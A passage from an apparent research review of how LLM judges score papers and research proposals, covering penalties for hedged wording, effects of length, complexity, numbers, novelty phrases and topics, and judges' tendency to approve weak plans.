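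The ratio is a poor guide to the size of the effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the highest ratio, but its average gap of 0.41 points is about half that of GLM 4.7. GLM's ratings vary more from run to run, so the hedged version scores higher by chance more often, which pulls the ratio toward 1. Gemini 3.5 Flash's ratings vary the most of the six models, so its ratio of 1.3 probably understates its preference for confident wording.

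The acceptance columns depend heavily on how close a judge's ratings are to the acceptance threshold. Gemma and Qwen accept nearly everything, so hedging hardly changed their decisions. Claude's average rating fell from 4.58 for the confident versions to 4.17 for the hedged ones, crossing the threshold and cutting its acceptance rate by about 18 percentage points. Noise explains some of Claude's reversals, but not why they went mostly in one direction, since its reversals between native and non-native versions split almost evenly, at 7.5% and 8.5%.

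Claude favored confident wording in both accepted and rejected papers. Among papers that ICLR had accepted, it rated the confident version higher for 44% and the hedged version higher for 6%. Among rejected papers, the figures were 37% and 5%. Claude had the highest preference ratio of the six models, even though its ratings of the original papers were closer to the human reviewers' average than a typical human reviewer's were.

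### Native and non-native English

Across all 504 papers, the six judges' preference ratios for native over non-native English ranged from 0.9 to 1.3, and none was distinguishable from 1. The check with deliberately biased judges, described earlier for three of the models, gives weaker support for this result in some of the others. When told to put weight on style, Gemma 3 preferred the native version 2.9 times as often as the non-native one, but Qwen3 VL and GLM 4.7 showed no reliable preference (ratios of 1.7 and 1.0). For those two, the rewrites may have been too subtle to reveal a bias.

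The non-native version differed only mildly, with a somewhat narrower vocabulary and less varied sentences, and was still grammatical, publishable English. The result is therefore weak evidence of how models would score drafts with real grammatical errors, and human reviewers may react differently.

For 126 papers, Claude Opus 5 also wrote versions in all four combinations of native or non-native English and confident or hedged wording. All six judges favored the non-native confident version over the native hedged one, which suggests that confidence affected scores more than native English did. The difference was statistically significant for four of the judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the non-native confident version higher for 24% of papers and the native hedged version higher for 4%. Between the native confident and non-native hedged versions, the ratio of wins to losses reached 9.1 for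 Gemma.

One of twelve comparisons hinted at a language effect. Among confident versions, GPT-5.5 preferred the native one for 13% of papers and the non-native one for 4%. With twelve comparisons, at least one result that strong would appear by chance about one time in five.

### Reward for boosters or penalty for hedges?

The hedged rewrite changed the wording far more than the confident rewrite did. The originals had 1.5 hedges and 1.9 boosters per 1,000 words, the confident versions had 0.8 and 3.2, and the hedged versions had 13.6 and 0.7. A 6,000-word paper would therefore have about 9 hedges in the original, 5 in the confident version and 82 in the hedged one. These counts fit the earlier suggestion that the originals were already fairly assertive. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) also fits that suggestion, as it examined 8,485 ICLR submissions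 from 2017 to 2025 and found significantly stronger rhetoric since 2023.

The average ratings show the same imbalance:

| Judge | Original | Native / non-native | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.6 / 3.6 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.5 / 4.5 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.7 / 4.7 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.2 / 7.2 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
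| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.0 / 8.0 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.2 / 6.1 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six judges rated the hedged versions significantly lower than the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma rated the confident versions significantly higher than the originals, by 0.07 and 0.12 points. Claude and Gemini rated the confident versions lower than the originals, Gemini by more than half a point.

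Confident wording alone can't explain that last drop, because Gemini's ratings fell just as far for the native and non-native versions. Something about the rewriting itself must have lowered the ratings. One possible cause is the instruction, used for all four rewrites, to delete every mention of an appendix, which could make a paper look less complete.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues did not include a neutral paraphrase, but the native and non-native versions can stand in for one. The same rewriter produced them under the same rules as the confident and hedged versions, and their hedging stayed near the original level, at 2.3 and 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words. Compared with them, the confident versions scored at most about 0.1 points higher with any judge. The hedged versions scored between 0.1 points (GPT-5.5) and 0.8 points (GLM 4.7) lower.

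Another test changed hedges and boosters separately. A program with word lists, rather than an LLM, edited the existing rewrites of all 504 papers, and three judges rated the results.

| Edit | GPT-5.5: edited / unedited higher | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add hedges to the confident version | 7% / 23% | 6% / 39% | 26% / 40% |
| Remove added boosters from the confident version | 14% / 15% | 14% / 23% | 28% / 31% |
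| Add boosters to the hedged version | 7% / 21% | 12% / 23% | 22% / 37% |

Adding hedges lowered the ratings from all three judges. Removing boosters affected only Claude's ratings. Adding boosters to the hedged version lowered every judge's ratings further, perhaps because a sentence that sounds both tentative and certain reads oddly.

But that oddness also weakens the first row, because a program that inserts words by rule may write clumsy sentences whatever the words are, and a judge could be reacting to the clumsiness. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini, the loss from about two extra boosters per 1,000 words was nearly as lopsided as the loss from about six extra hedges. Only Claude reacted clearly more strongly to the hedges than to the boosters. The fluent rewrites by Claude Opus 5 are therefore better evidence for a hedging penalty, and this test is supporting evidence.

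In the experiment by Li and colleagues, too, cautious wording generally lowered full papers' scores more than assertive wording raised them. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the rewriter and the ordinary review prompt, Claude Sonnet 5 took off 0.50 points for caution and gave no reward for assertiveness (−0.06). Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite took off 0.48 and added 0.10. GPT-5 mini took off 0.38 for caution and added 0.38 for assertiveness, so some judges do reward bold wording. GPT-5.5 again reacted only slightly to caution, taking off 0.16.

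These results don't show how heavy boosting would affect scores. The confident rewrites by Macharla Vasu and colleagues contained only about one more booster per 1,000 words than the originals, and their instructions prohibited hype. The conclusion that the effect is mostly a penalty for hedging applies to the range of wording they tested, which went much further toward caution than toward certainty.

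### Why judges might penalize hedges

All six judges gave the confident version higher scores for soundness, significance and evidence, and their written reviews were more favorable about its methodology, theory and contribution. The judges appear to treat a cautious tone as a sign of weaker science. The simplest explanation, that hedged prose is harder to read, fits the results less well. If it were right, clarity scores should have fallen most consistently, but three of the six judges showed no significant difference in clarity between the versions.

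The penalty might also have come from the review prompt, which included an instruction not to give vague or unconvincing sections the benefit of the doubt. Removing that instruction, along with the criteria and the description of the rating scale, barely changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's preference ratio on 126 papers (9.0 before, 8.8 after). Telling the same judge to put substantial weight on style lowered the ratio to 4.0. With so few papers the drop could be chance, but the ratio should have risen if the judge simply considered hedging bad style.

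Training may also contribute to the penalty. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined reward models, whose scores developers use to train chatbots. Their accuracy at picking correct answers fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer expressed uncertainty. A chatbot trained on such scores might learn to mark down expressions of uncertainty when it acts as a judge, although nobody has traced the penalty in these six judges to their training.

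Older judges had a similar problem with much simpler texts. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) used GPT-4o to insert phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "very confidently" into short factual answers. The judges saw a reference answer, so they could check correctness directly. As a judge, GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of one set of correct answers in neutral wording, 91.2% with confident phrases and 73.7% with hedges. Llama-3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8% with hedges. GPT-4-turbo was an exception and accepted slightly more answers with hedges than in neutral wording. Human judges were almost unaffected, with an accuracy of 87.3% on neutral answers and 87.0% on hedged ones.

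### Does heavy hedging change the claim?

Hedging doesn't change whether a short answer is correct. But it can weaken a scientific claim, so a paper with 82 hedges may claim less than the original and deserve a lower score.

The automatic checks give this objection some support. AlignScore, the stricter measure of factual consistency, was lowest for the hedged versions, at 0.895, compared with 0.965 for the confident ones. Macharla Vasu and colleagues reply that the measure is sensitive to hedges and boosters. When they deleted those words before comparing the texts, the score for the hedged versions rose to 0.935, while the score for the confident ones stayed at 0.965.

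This reply accounts for only a little over half of the gap, and their own sample passages suggest what may explain some of the rest. Where the original says "We therefore evaluate", the hedged version has "We therefore attempt to assess", and "while preserving" becomes "while seeking to preserve". These edits cast doubt on whether the authors succeeded in doing what they describe. More fundamentally, deleting the hedges first shows only that the rest of the text is intact, and the dispute is over whether the hedges themselves carry content.

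The scores on the separate criteria are more informative. A paper that claims less may well be less significant, but weaker claims need less support, so its soundness and evidence scores should hold steady or rise. Instead, all six judges scored the more cautious version lower on soundness and evidence than the confident version.

A full paper contains the results, so a judge able to assess them has less need to guess the quality of the work from the authors' tone. This weakens one defense of the judges, that 82 hedges would be a warning sign in a real submission because authors know their own work best.

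### From papers to proposals

A proposal has no results, so the applicant's tone is one of the few clues to whether the plan will work, which could make the penalty for hedging larger. The penalty could also be smaller, because nobody knows the outcome of a study before running it, so "we expect" is normal in a proposal and a judge may ignore it. The closest test on research ideas is the overconfident variant in SciStyleBench, but Ji and colleagues don't report whether it raised or lowered scores.

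A test on proposals would have to separate two kinds of hedge that the experiments on papers mixed. In the tomato proposal, "the dawn group may be heavier" expresses doubt about the result, which is the reason for doing the experiment. "We will try to water half of them at dawn" expresses doubt about the plan, which is a good reason to lower the feasibility score. A judge that penalized both equally would give applicants a reason to delete their hedges, including the hedge that marks the assumption most in need of checking.

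## Do length, technical vocabulary and fashionable topics raise the score?

Most of the evidence on length, vocabulary and topic is correlational, and much of it comes from abstracts of published articles. ChatGPT tends to give higher scores to abstracts with long words and long sentences. Longer texts score higher in some settings and lower in others, and some very fashionable topics score poorly. One small experiment found that numbers in the text raise the score, but they also carry information.

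### Length

LLM judges have a reputation for favoring long texts, mostly because of how they grade chatbot answers. In *Play Favorites* (2025), for example, judges' ratings rose with answer length. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as how often a judge picks the correct answer when it is the longer of two, minus how often it does so when it is the shorter. A judge that is right 90% of the time in the first case and 70% in the second has a length bias of 0.2. This measure needs a known correct answer, which a pair of proposals doesn't have.

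The preference for longer answers may not carry over to scientific texts. A chatbot can answer in a line or a page, and the longer answer usually contains more information. Abstracts and proposals often have word limits, so most authors fill the available space and have to cut one sentence to add another. Differences in length then depend partly on the customs of a field or journal. A longer plan also gives the judge more to criticize.

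Kousha and Thelwall (2026) found that the link between abstract length and ChatGPT's scores varied by field. Their study, *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, covered 99,277 journal articles that universities had submitted to the Research Excellence Framework (REF) 2021, the UK's national research assessment. Three ChatGPT models (4o, 4o mini and 5 mini) scored each article's title and abstract on the REF's scale from 1 to 4, and the researchers averaged the results. Longer abstracts scored higher in 22 of 34 fields and lower in seven. The rank correlation between length and score was 0.218 in history and 0.214 in philosophy, but −0.188 in biological sciences and −0.311 in clinical medicine.

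The comparison with experts is less reliable. The REF had deleted its scores for individual articles, so Kousha and Thelwall gave every article the average score of its department. These averages correlated significantly with abstract length in 15 fields, and the correlation was negative in 12 of them. But the abstract of the journal version, *Which abstract stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026), reports mostly positive correlations for both length and complexity, so it is unclear whether the experts preferred shorter abstracts.

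For full papers, *MMReview* (2025) found that LLM reviewers' average scores rose with length, while human reviewers' scores didn't follow the same pattern. But longer papers may contain more experiments, and AI-written papers have scored higher than human-written ones despite being shorter.

The evidence closest to funding decisions comes from *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), in which two LLM judges compared AI-written research proposals on 100 topics. The longer proposal won only 18.1% to 46.5% of the decided comparisons, depending on the judge, the criterion and the setting. The prompt included an instruction to ignore length, so the result doesn't show how the judges would choose without it. Length also depended on which system wrote the proposal. AI Scientist-v2 averaged 931 words and Chain of Ideas 2,175, so Chain of Ideas' proposals may have lost because their ideas were worse, not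 because they were longer.

A narrower comparison, between InsightAgents and AI Scientist-v2 only, avoids part of this problem. Across topics, the correlation between how much longer the InsightAgents proposal was and how well it scored was between 0.06 and 0.21. With 100 topics, a correlation below about 0.2 is hard to distinguish from zero, so there may be a slight preference for length or none.

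In *Ideation Arena* (2026), human experts slightly preferred longer proposals, choosing them in 52.8% to 58.7% of comparisons between AI systems with similar ratings. Their overall verdicts also closely followed how specific the proposals were, so added detail may have justified some of those choices. Separating length from detail requires an experiment that lengthens proposals without adding detail. The verbose variant in SciStyleBench doesn't quite do this, because its rewriter could add detail.

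### Long words and long sentences

Kousha and Thelwall measured complexity mainly with the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

An abstract with 20 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of about 11. At 2.0 syllables per word, the grade is about 16. The formula counts syllables, so it can't distinguish a technical term like "photosynthesis" from padding like "utilization", which also has five.

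ChatGPT's scores rose with the grade level in 23 of the 34 fields and fell in one. The departmental averages rose with it in nine fields and fell in six. In engineering, for example, the correlation was 0.215 for ChatGPT and 0.073 for the experts, and in chemistry it was 0.212 and 0.083. These correlations are modest, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in ranks.

Departmental averages hide the differences between articles, which weakens any correlation with those averages. Kousha and Thelwall therefore repeated the comparison in six health and life science fields, using human scores for 500 individual articles in each. The table shows the correlations with grade level. The last column gives a rough estimate of what ChatGPT's correlation would be if its scores were as noisy as a single grant reviewer's.

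| Field | ChatGPT | Human scores | ChatGPT with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Public health | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Allied health professions | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Psychology | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Biological sciences | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Agriculture | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The human scores are Thelwall's own estimates, so they contain one person's errors, while the ChatGPT scores are averages over repeated runs of three models. Random error in a score weakens its correlations with other measures. Agreement between individual grant reviewers in Yusuf's study was only 0.24. If Thelwall's estimates were that noisy, their correlations would shrink to about half their true size, because the square root of 0.24 is 0.49.

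That would explain all of the gap in psychology and agriculture and most of it in clinical medicine. With 500 articles per field, chance could explain what remains in public health and the allied health professions. Thelwall may be more consistent than a grant reviewer, in which case more of the gap is real. Even so, these figures are weak evidence that ChatGPT rewards complexity more than people do.

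The humanities provide somewhat better evidence, because noise can weaken a correlation but doesn't systematically reverse it. In philosophy, departments' average expert scores fell as abstracts became harder to read (−0.112), while ChatGPT's scores rose with the number of syllables per word (0.211). The expert scores are still averages for departments, not scores for individual articles.

ChatGPT may give complex abstracts higher scores because of their wording, or because they describe better research. Citations offer little support for the second explanation, since articles with more complex abstracts tended to have slightly fewer citations in several biomedical and technical fields. There is also some evidence against the first. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested non-native versions of papers, and their narrower vocabulary hardly changed the scores. But these were mild edits to full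 papers, and wording could matter more when a model has only an abstract to judge.

### Numbers

In *Surface or Substance?*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Al-Amodi (2026) tested the effect of numbers in an experiment. GPT-4o-mini scored 63 abstracts of ICLR 2024 submissions on a scale of 1 to 100, before and after an edit.

Al-Amodi replaced the figures in 36 of the abstracts with words by hand. In one, a balanced accuracy of 86.6% became "high balanced accuracy", and an average improvement of 30.5% became an improvement of unstated size. These edits lowered the score by 1.97 points on average (p = 0.002). The other 27 abstracts had no such figures, so Al-Amodi used the AI search tool Perplexity to suggest some from the full papers, then checked and added them. The average score rose by 1.64 points (p = 0.034).

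GPT-4o-mini gave almost every abstract a score in the low 80s out of 100, and the scores of the 36 original abstracts had a standard deviation of 2.89. Removing the numbers lowered scores by about two points on average, or two-thirds of a standard deviation. The 16 rejected papers lost 2.56 points and the 11 accepted ones only 0.45, but with so few papers this difference could be due to chance.

The removal result is more convincing. Those edits shortened the abstracts by only about two words on average, so length can't explain the drop. The additions made the abstracts about 40 words longer and were written by another LLM, and GPT-4o-mini may score text higher just because an LLM wrote it. Al-Amodi argues that length played no part, because the abstracts that gained more words didn't gain more points. But nearly all of them became much longer, and 27 abstracts are too few to rule out a moderate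 relationship. Neither half of the experiment included a neutral edit as a control.

A bigger problem is the claim that the scientific content stayed the same. "An improvement of 30.5%" is a more specific claim than "an improvement", and the added numbers were true facts about the papers. The prompt also limited the judge to what the abstract stated, so the judge had good reason to score the version with numbers higher.

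Changing the value of a number would show whether a judge uses it as information. Suppose the tomato proposal came in three versions, with "many seedlings", "200 seedlings" and "4 seedlings". A judge that uses the value should score the version with four seedlings lowest, because four plants are too few to reveal a plausible difference. If it scores 4 as highly as 200 and both above "many", it is responding to the presence of a digit. A fourth version could add a uselessly precise detail, such as a greenhouse door height of 2.134 meters.

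Al-Amodi found that the score change didn't depend on how many numbers an edit removed, and suggests that GPT-4o-mini responds to whether numbers are present. The sample is too small to establish that, and the experiment never changed a number's value. The edits also removed results and statements of scale, such as the size of a dataset, together, and only the effect of removing statements of scale could carry over to proposals.

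### Jargon and buzzwords

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that inserts buzzwords or fashionable method names into otherwise identical proposals. The evidence for the common claim that jargon raises LLM judges' scores is therefore indirect, such as the correlation between long words and scores.

Stock phrases about novelty are the closest thing to buzzwords that a large study has tested. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, searched 98,820 REF abstracts for 282 three-word phrases, such as "the first attempt" and "an innovative approach". About 17.5% of the abstracts contained at least one. On the four-point scale, ChatGPT scored these abstracts 0.080 points higher in health and life sciences and up to 0.106 points higher in the other areas.

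The difference was mostly in originality. In health and life sciences, abstracts with a novelty phrase scored 0.116 points higher on originality, 0.023 higher on significance and 0.002 higher on rigor. ChatGPT may give higher scores because an abstract claims novelty, or the work may really be newer. Among abstracts with a novelty phrase, those with "report the first" scored 0.348 points above the rest on originality, and those with "the first time" only 0.106. Both phrases are used to claim a first, so the gap probably reflects the work being reported more than the word "first".

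Experiments on papers make some direct effect likely. Li and colleagues found that more assertive claims, including claims of novelty, slightly raised the scores of full papers. Kousha and Thelwall cite an experiment on 80 rejected conference papers in which AI reviewers' ratings rose after the abstracts were reframed to stress novelty. But ratings also rose after simple rephrasing, so part of the gain may have come from the rewriting itself.

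One study suggests the opposite about jargon. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Surface the Unwritten Code of Science and Society*, used LLMs to explain the scores that human reviewers gave to computer science papers. They first asked o3-mini, without showing it any papers, why one paper might look stronger than another. They then showed it pairs in which one paper had scored clearly higher and asked for explanations. GPT-4o checked how many of 5,000 such pairs each explanation fitted.

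| Weakness of the lower-scoring paper | How often o3-mini named it without data | Share of pairs it fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Not theoretically rigorous | 92% | 18% |
| Too few tests of robustness | 84% | 28% |
| Poor connection to neighboring fields | 6% | 77% |
| Requires dense background knowledge | 2% | 59% |
| Presentation too complicated | 14% | 50% |

Bao and colleagues conclude that context and storytelling matter more in practice than official ideals suggest. If so, heavy jargon should hurt a paper by making it denser and harder to connect with other fields.

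The evidence for this is limited. One column measures how readily a model thinks of an explanation, while the other measures how widely a different model applies it. GPT-4o also read its own structured summaries, which would have removed much of the original wording and made rigor hard to check. The scores came from people, so the study shows how LLMs explain human preferences, not what LLMs prefer when they score.

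A direct test of jargon would have to distinguish several kinds of change. Replacing "tomato" with "*Solanum lycopersicum*" makes the proposal more technical without changing the plan. Calling the work "a precision-irrigation paradigm" adds a buzzword and perhaps a vague promise. Adding "We will analyze the weights with a deep neural network" introduces a fashionable method but makes the analysis worse, since comparing two averages would be enough. A judge should lower the score for that last version, and a judge that raised it would be rewarding a fashionable method despite the worse analysis.

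### Fashionable topics

A topic is part of a proposal's substance, so a preference for certain topics isn't strictly a surface-feature bias. The preference still matters here because applicants can mention a popular topic that has little to do with their plan, and because correlational studies can't easily separate the effects of words and topics.

In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B, score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals. Thelwall then compared how often each word in the titles and abstracts occurred in the higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves of the articles. The table gives some results for GPT-OSS-120B.

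| Word | Higher-scoring half | Lower-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| we | 55.5% | 39.1% |
| novel | 12.0% | 6.1% |
| virus | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| genome | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| hospital | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| questionnaire | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| objectives | 2.5% | 8.0% |

Research on viruses, genes and cells scored well, and research on patients, students and surveys scored poorly. Gemma's scores followed a similar pattern. Some of this could reflect differences between journals, but "we" was also associated with higher scores within 11 of the 15 journals, and "novel" within five.

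The low score for "objectives" may help explain why longer abstracts did worse in clinical medicine. The word is a typical heading in the structured abstracts that many medical journals require, and structured abstracts tend to be long. If they mostly describe patient studies, longer abstracts may do worse only because patient studies score lower.

Fashion alone does not explain the pattern well. Covid-19 research was among the lowest-scoring groups, even though the articles date from 2020 to 2023, when the topic was very fashionable. In the journal *Cancers*, GPT-OSS-120B also gave below-average scores to machine-learning research. The names of two once-fashionable image-recognition networks from 2014, "VGG16" and "GoogLeNet", were each associated with lower scores in one journal.

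Thelwall had no human scores for these articles, so the preferences may be justified. Earlier research found that experts also gave lower scores to surveys and studies of patients. But Gemma gave relatively higher scores to articles on machine learning, while GPT-OSS-120B gave relatively higher scores to articles on viruses. Both sets of scores can't reflect the relative quality of the articles on these topics, so at least one model has a topic bias. A funder that relied on a single model would apply any topic bias it had to every applicant.

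The table rates how well the evidence supports an effect of each feature on the scores of research proposals.

| Feature | Direction | Kind of evidence | Strength for proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Mixed | Correlational: abstracts, full papers, AI-written proposals | Weak |
| Long words and sentences | Usually higher | Correlational: abstracts. A mild change of vocabulary in full papers had little effect | Weak |
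| Numbers | Higher | Experimental: 63 abstracts, one judge | Weak, and partly deserved |
| Novelty claims | Higher | Correlational: abstracts. Experimental: papers | Moderate |
| Jargon and buzzwords | Unknown | Indirect only | Very weak |
| Fashionable topics | Mixed | Correlational: life science articles | Weak |

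## Do judges reward novelty and importance over feasibility and soundness?

The evidence that LLM judges are too lenient is stronger than the evidence for the common complaint that they prize exciting ideas over workable ones. Most judges approve too many weak plans, and they often miss flaws, or notice them and approve anyway. There is little sign that they sacrifice workability for excitement more readily than researchers do. When models compared AI safety proposals, they gave novelty less weight than researchers did.

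The common complaint that judges favor novelty and importance over soundness mixes up three failings. Suppose the tomato proposal has the flaw from the earlier table, so the dawn group also gets twice as much water and nobody could tell whether the hour or the amount made the difference. A judge might approve this plan because it fails to detect the extra water, because it detects the problem but gives more weight to the chance of growing more food in a warming climate, or because it approves nearly every proposal. The verdict is the same in each case, so it takes different experiments to tell these failings apart.

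### Judges approve too many weak plans

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges can reject a badly designed study before anyone runs it. From 35,209 ICLR submissions, they kept 1,099 whose reviewers largely agreed that soundness was high (641 papers, averaging at least 3 out of 4) or low (458 papers, averaging 2 or less). Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each paper into a proposal by extracting the hypothesis and the planned experiments, mostly in the original words, and leaving out the results. Twelve models then wrote a justification for each proposal and labeled its soundness high or low.

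The table shows how often some of the judges approved weak and sound proposals, and the gap between the two rates in percentage points. The gap would be 100 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guessed. The strict prompt told the judges to answer "low" unless the plan was clearly rigorous.

| Judge | Standard: weak / sound approved | Gap | Strict: weak / sound approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
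| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.0% / 99.4% | 1 | 60.7% / 76.1% | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 94.5% / 98.9% | 4 | 12.9% / 25.0% | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.3% / 98.1% | 18 | 23.6% / 60.4% | 37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.0% / 96.1% | 22 | 10.9% / 35.9% | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% / 97.2% | 25 | 27.8% / 66.4% | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% / 94.8% | 32 | 5.6% / 18.8% | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% / 74.6% | 39 | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0 |
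| Average of all twelve | 74.0% / 91.8% | 18 | 19.9% / 36.2% | 16 |

The strict prompt cut approvals of weak proposals from 74.0% to 19.9%, but it also cut approvals of sound ones from 91.8% to 36.2%. The average gap between the two rates hardly changed, so the judges became stricter overall but no better at telling sound plans from weak ones. Results varied widely by model. GPT-5.4 had the widest gap with the standard prompt but rejected every proposal with the strict one, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash improved a good deal.

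The ICLR scores are an imperfect standard because reviewers read whole papers and may have marked a paper down for its results or a faulty proof, neither of which appears in the extracted proposal. Twelve machine-learning researchers therefore judged 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. With the standard prompt, the LLM judges still approved 64.8% of the proposals these experts considered unsound, and 91.1% of those they considered sound.

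The published percentages imply that the experts accepted only 86 of the 327 proposals. Measured against the ICLR scores, they approved 17 of 208 weak proposals (8%) and 69 of 119 sound ones (58%), a gap of 50 points. The widest gap for any LLM judge on the same proposals was 38 points, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the standard prompt. The experts therefore separated the two groups better than any of the models did, although they rejected many plans that had led to well-regarded papers.

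Training chatbots to be agreeable doesn't seem to explain the leniency. Ho and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-35B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and it approved 81.0% of the weak proposals before and 80.8% after. It was also more lenient than the smallest Qwen3.5 model, which has 2 billion parameters and approved 69.0% of the weak proposals. But the larger model was better at telling sound proposals from weak ones. It approved 92.8% of the sound proposals, compared with 71.8% for the smallest model, so the gap between its approval rates for sound and weak proposals was 12 percentage points rather than 3.

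The prompt may be part of the cause. It defined "high" as a strong scientific contribution with a clear and meaningful hypothesis, and "low" as a weak contribution with, for example, a trivial hypothesis or fundamental flaws. It had no rating for an interesting plan with a moderate flaw. The definitions also mixed importance with soundness, so a judge that approved a promising but shaky plan could have been following its instructions.

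### Why leniency is not a surface-feature bias

Suppose a judge adds two points to the score of every tomato proposal. The hollow version rises from 5.1 to 7.1 and passes a threshold of 7, but the grand version still scores 0.6 points higher than the paraphrase. The judge has become more lenient, but its response to wording hasn't changed.

The two problems also affect users differently. A funder with money for ten proposals takes the top ten however generous the scores are, so grand wording is a bigger concern for it than leniency. Both problems matter for an automated research system that runs every idea its judge approves.

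Ho and colleagues did not test rewrites, so their main results can't show how much wording contributed to the approvals. There are some signs that packaging isn't the main cause. The judges saw only the hypothesis and the experiments, in a common format, and not the abstract, where authors often make their broadest claims. The high rate of false approvals also appeared at every level of writing quality. (Wording can still move feasibility scores, as SciStyleBench showed.)

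Ho and colleagues compared the LLM judges with simple rules that ignored the proposals' content. A rule based on length approved 41.5% of the weak proposals and 63.3% of the sound ones, and a rule based on the number of experiments approved 35.6% and 52.3%. These rules reject too many sound proposals, whereas the LLM judges approve too many weak ones. Ho and colleagues conclude that such features alone can't explain the judges' leniency.

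But the balance between the two kinds of error depends on the cutoff, and a length rule with a more generous cutoff would also approve too many proposals. The gaps are more informative, at 22 points for length, 17 for the number of experiments and 18 for the average judge. Length alone therefore separates sound from weak proposals about as well as a typical LLM judge does, although the length rule had the advantage of a cutoff based on the same proposals. The judges may be relying partly on length, which one could test by checking whether the weak proposals they approved were longer than the weak ones they rejected.

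### Flaws that judges miss and flaws that they forgive

Judges do notice a flaw if it is large enough. Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and replaced the datasets and measures with ones from a different field, so that the experiments no longer tested the hypothesis. GPT-5.4's approvals fell from 77% to 1%. A judge that looked only at style and layout would have approved about as many as before. However, GPT-5.4 was already the strictest of the twelve judges, and few real proposals contain such crude errors.

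Judges sometimes notice an ordinary flaw and let it pass. One proposal promised a speech-processing model that would run more efficiently, but it listed no measure of efficiency. GPT-5.4 pointed out the omission and still rated the plan as sound. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the plan might already cover these measurements implicitly. Ho and colleagues suspect that judges give too much weight to familiar benchmarks, standard comparisons and tests of individual components. If so, judges are swayed by how thorough a plan looks rather than how exciting the idea is. Ho and colleagues offer their explanation only as a hypothesis, based on a few selected cases.

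Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, tested LLM reviewers on subtler flaws planted in real grant applications. They devised 42 flaws for six computer science proposals to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a UK public funder. Open-weight GPT-OSS models reviewed the altered applications in one pass, section by section, or as a "council" of five personas, such as a cost analyst and a methodological skeptic. Three other LLMs then checked whether each review criticized the planted flaw.

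The reviews caught only about one flaw in five (21.2%). The table shows the share that they clearly identified, calculated from the published counts.

| Type of flaw | Example | One pass | Section by section | All three systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The call asks for something else | 35% | 53% | 41% |
| Funding | An inflated budget | 26% | 36% | 29% |
| Timeline | Too much work in too little time | 21% | 27% | 21% |
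| Impact | Irrelevant partners in place of key ones | 4% | 30% | 14% |
| Competency | Key staff missing | 7% | 11% | 8% |
| Clarity | Vague methods, unexplained abbreviations | 1% | 15% | 6% |

In the one-pass reviews, the judges noticed damage to a proposal's budget or schedule more often than damage to its impact, the opposite of what would be expected if they cared mostly about promise. In the section-by-section reviews, the three rates were fairly close. The comparison is rough because some planted flaws were more serious or more obvious than others. The alignment figure isn't comparable with the rest because Thorne and colleagues planted those flaws in the funder's call for proposals, and they suspect that the models had learned from public examples what a normal call looks like.

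Reviewing section by section worked best, perhaps because each prompt was shorter than a one-pass prompt, which often exceeded 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). But the section-by-section system was also more critical overall. About 48% of its comments were negative, compared with 42% for one-pass reviews and 22% for the council, and a reviewer that criticizes more things will find more of the planted flaws by chance.

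Thorne and colleagues think the reviews never objected to unexplained abbreviations because the models work out the missing meaning from context instead of treating it as a problem. This may explain the poor results on clarity. Claude Opus 4.6 may have done something similar when it assumed that the speech proposal already covered the missing measurements. Filling in an abbreviation doesn't change the plan, but a judge that fills in a missing method scores a better plan than the applicant wrote. A vague proposal could gain from this even without grand language.

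### What decides the choice between two proposals?

Finding out whether judges overweight promise requires measuring what their choices depend on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) did this for short AI safety proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Experienced safety researchers scored the proposals, and language models predicted which one the researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs. Most models did no better than chance.

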